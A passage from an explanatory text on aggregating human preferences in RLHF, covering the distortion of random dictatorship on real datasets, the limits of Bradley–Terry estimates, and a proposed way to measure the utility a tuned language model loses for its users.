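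Random dictatorship has no finite worst-case guarantee on this measure, yet it lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable average in all four datasets. The bad case arises only when a minority's very strong preference opposes the majority's weak one, and Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find that structure. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good and disagreed about how much they mattered. Disagreement about which features were good was more common in the trolley problems and the language-model responses.

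This is some of the best evidence that distortion in real populations is lower than in the worst case, but it depends on estimates of preference strength. These come from separate Bradley–Terry fits, which cannot distinguish a careless annotator with strong preferences from a careful one with weak preferences. If the minority in a dataset chose carelessly, the analysis could miss the strong minority preferences it was meant to detect.

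Part of the shortfall measured for RLHF comes from the model's randomness and not from how RLHF combines preferences. In these experiments, the model returns each response with the probability that the fitted reward predicts, so on average it has the same effect as following a random annotator on each query. Suppose 70% of people prefer x to y by 1, the rest prefer y by 1, and nobody makes mistakes. The model returns x 70% of the time and gains 0.08 over a coin toss. RLHF that strongly maximised the reward would always return x, because the fitted reward ranks x first, and would gain 0.2.

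### What it would take to measure a tuned model

None of these three groups tuned a language model and then measured how much average utility its users lost. Aouad and colleagues compared reward estimates, Brodkey and colleagues chose among four coffees or six fixed answers, and Wojtowicz and colleagues modelled choices between two options at a time. A language model can return far more responses, and its training also changes the features that the reward model and the policy use. The theory of Wojtowicz and colleagues holds exactly only when those features stay fixed, and they leave the size of the error that arises when the features change for future work.

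To measure the loss directly, a researcher could sample responses from the reference model and the tuned model, then ask a random sample of users to rate them all on a common scale. The loss would be expressed as a ratio, with the average rating of the best policy within the same KL distance of the reference model divided by the tuned model's average rating. The researcher would search for that best policy using one group of users' ratings and evaluate it using another group's. Using the same ratings for both would make the best policy look better than it is, a bias that Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge in their own benchmark.

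This search could consider only the responses that people had rated. An unrated response might be better, so apart from sampling error, the measured ratio would be a lower bound on the loss for that prompt and population. It would also be a lower bound on the method's distortion, because the loss could be greater for another population.
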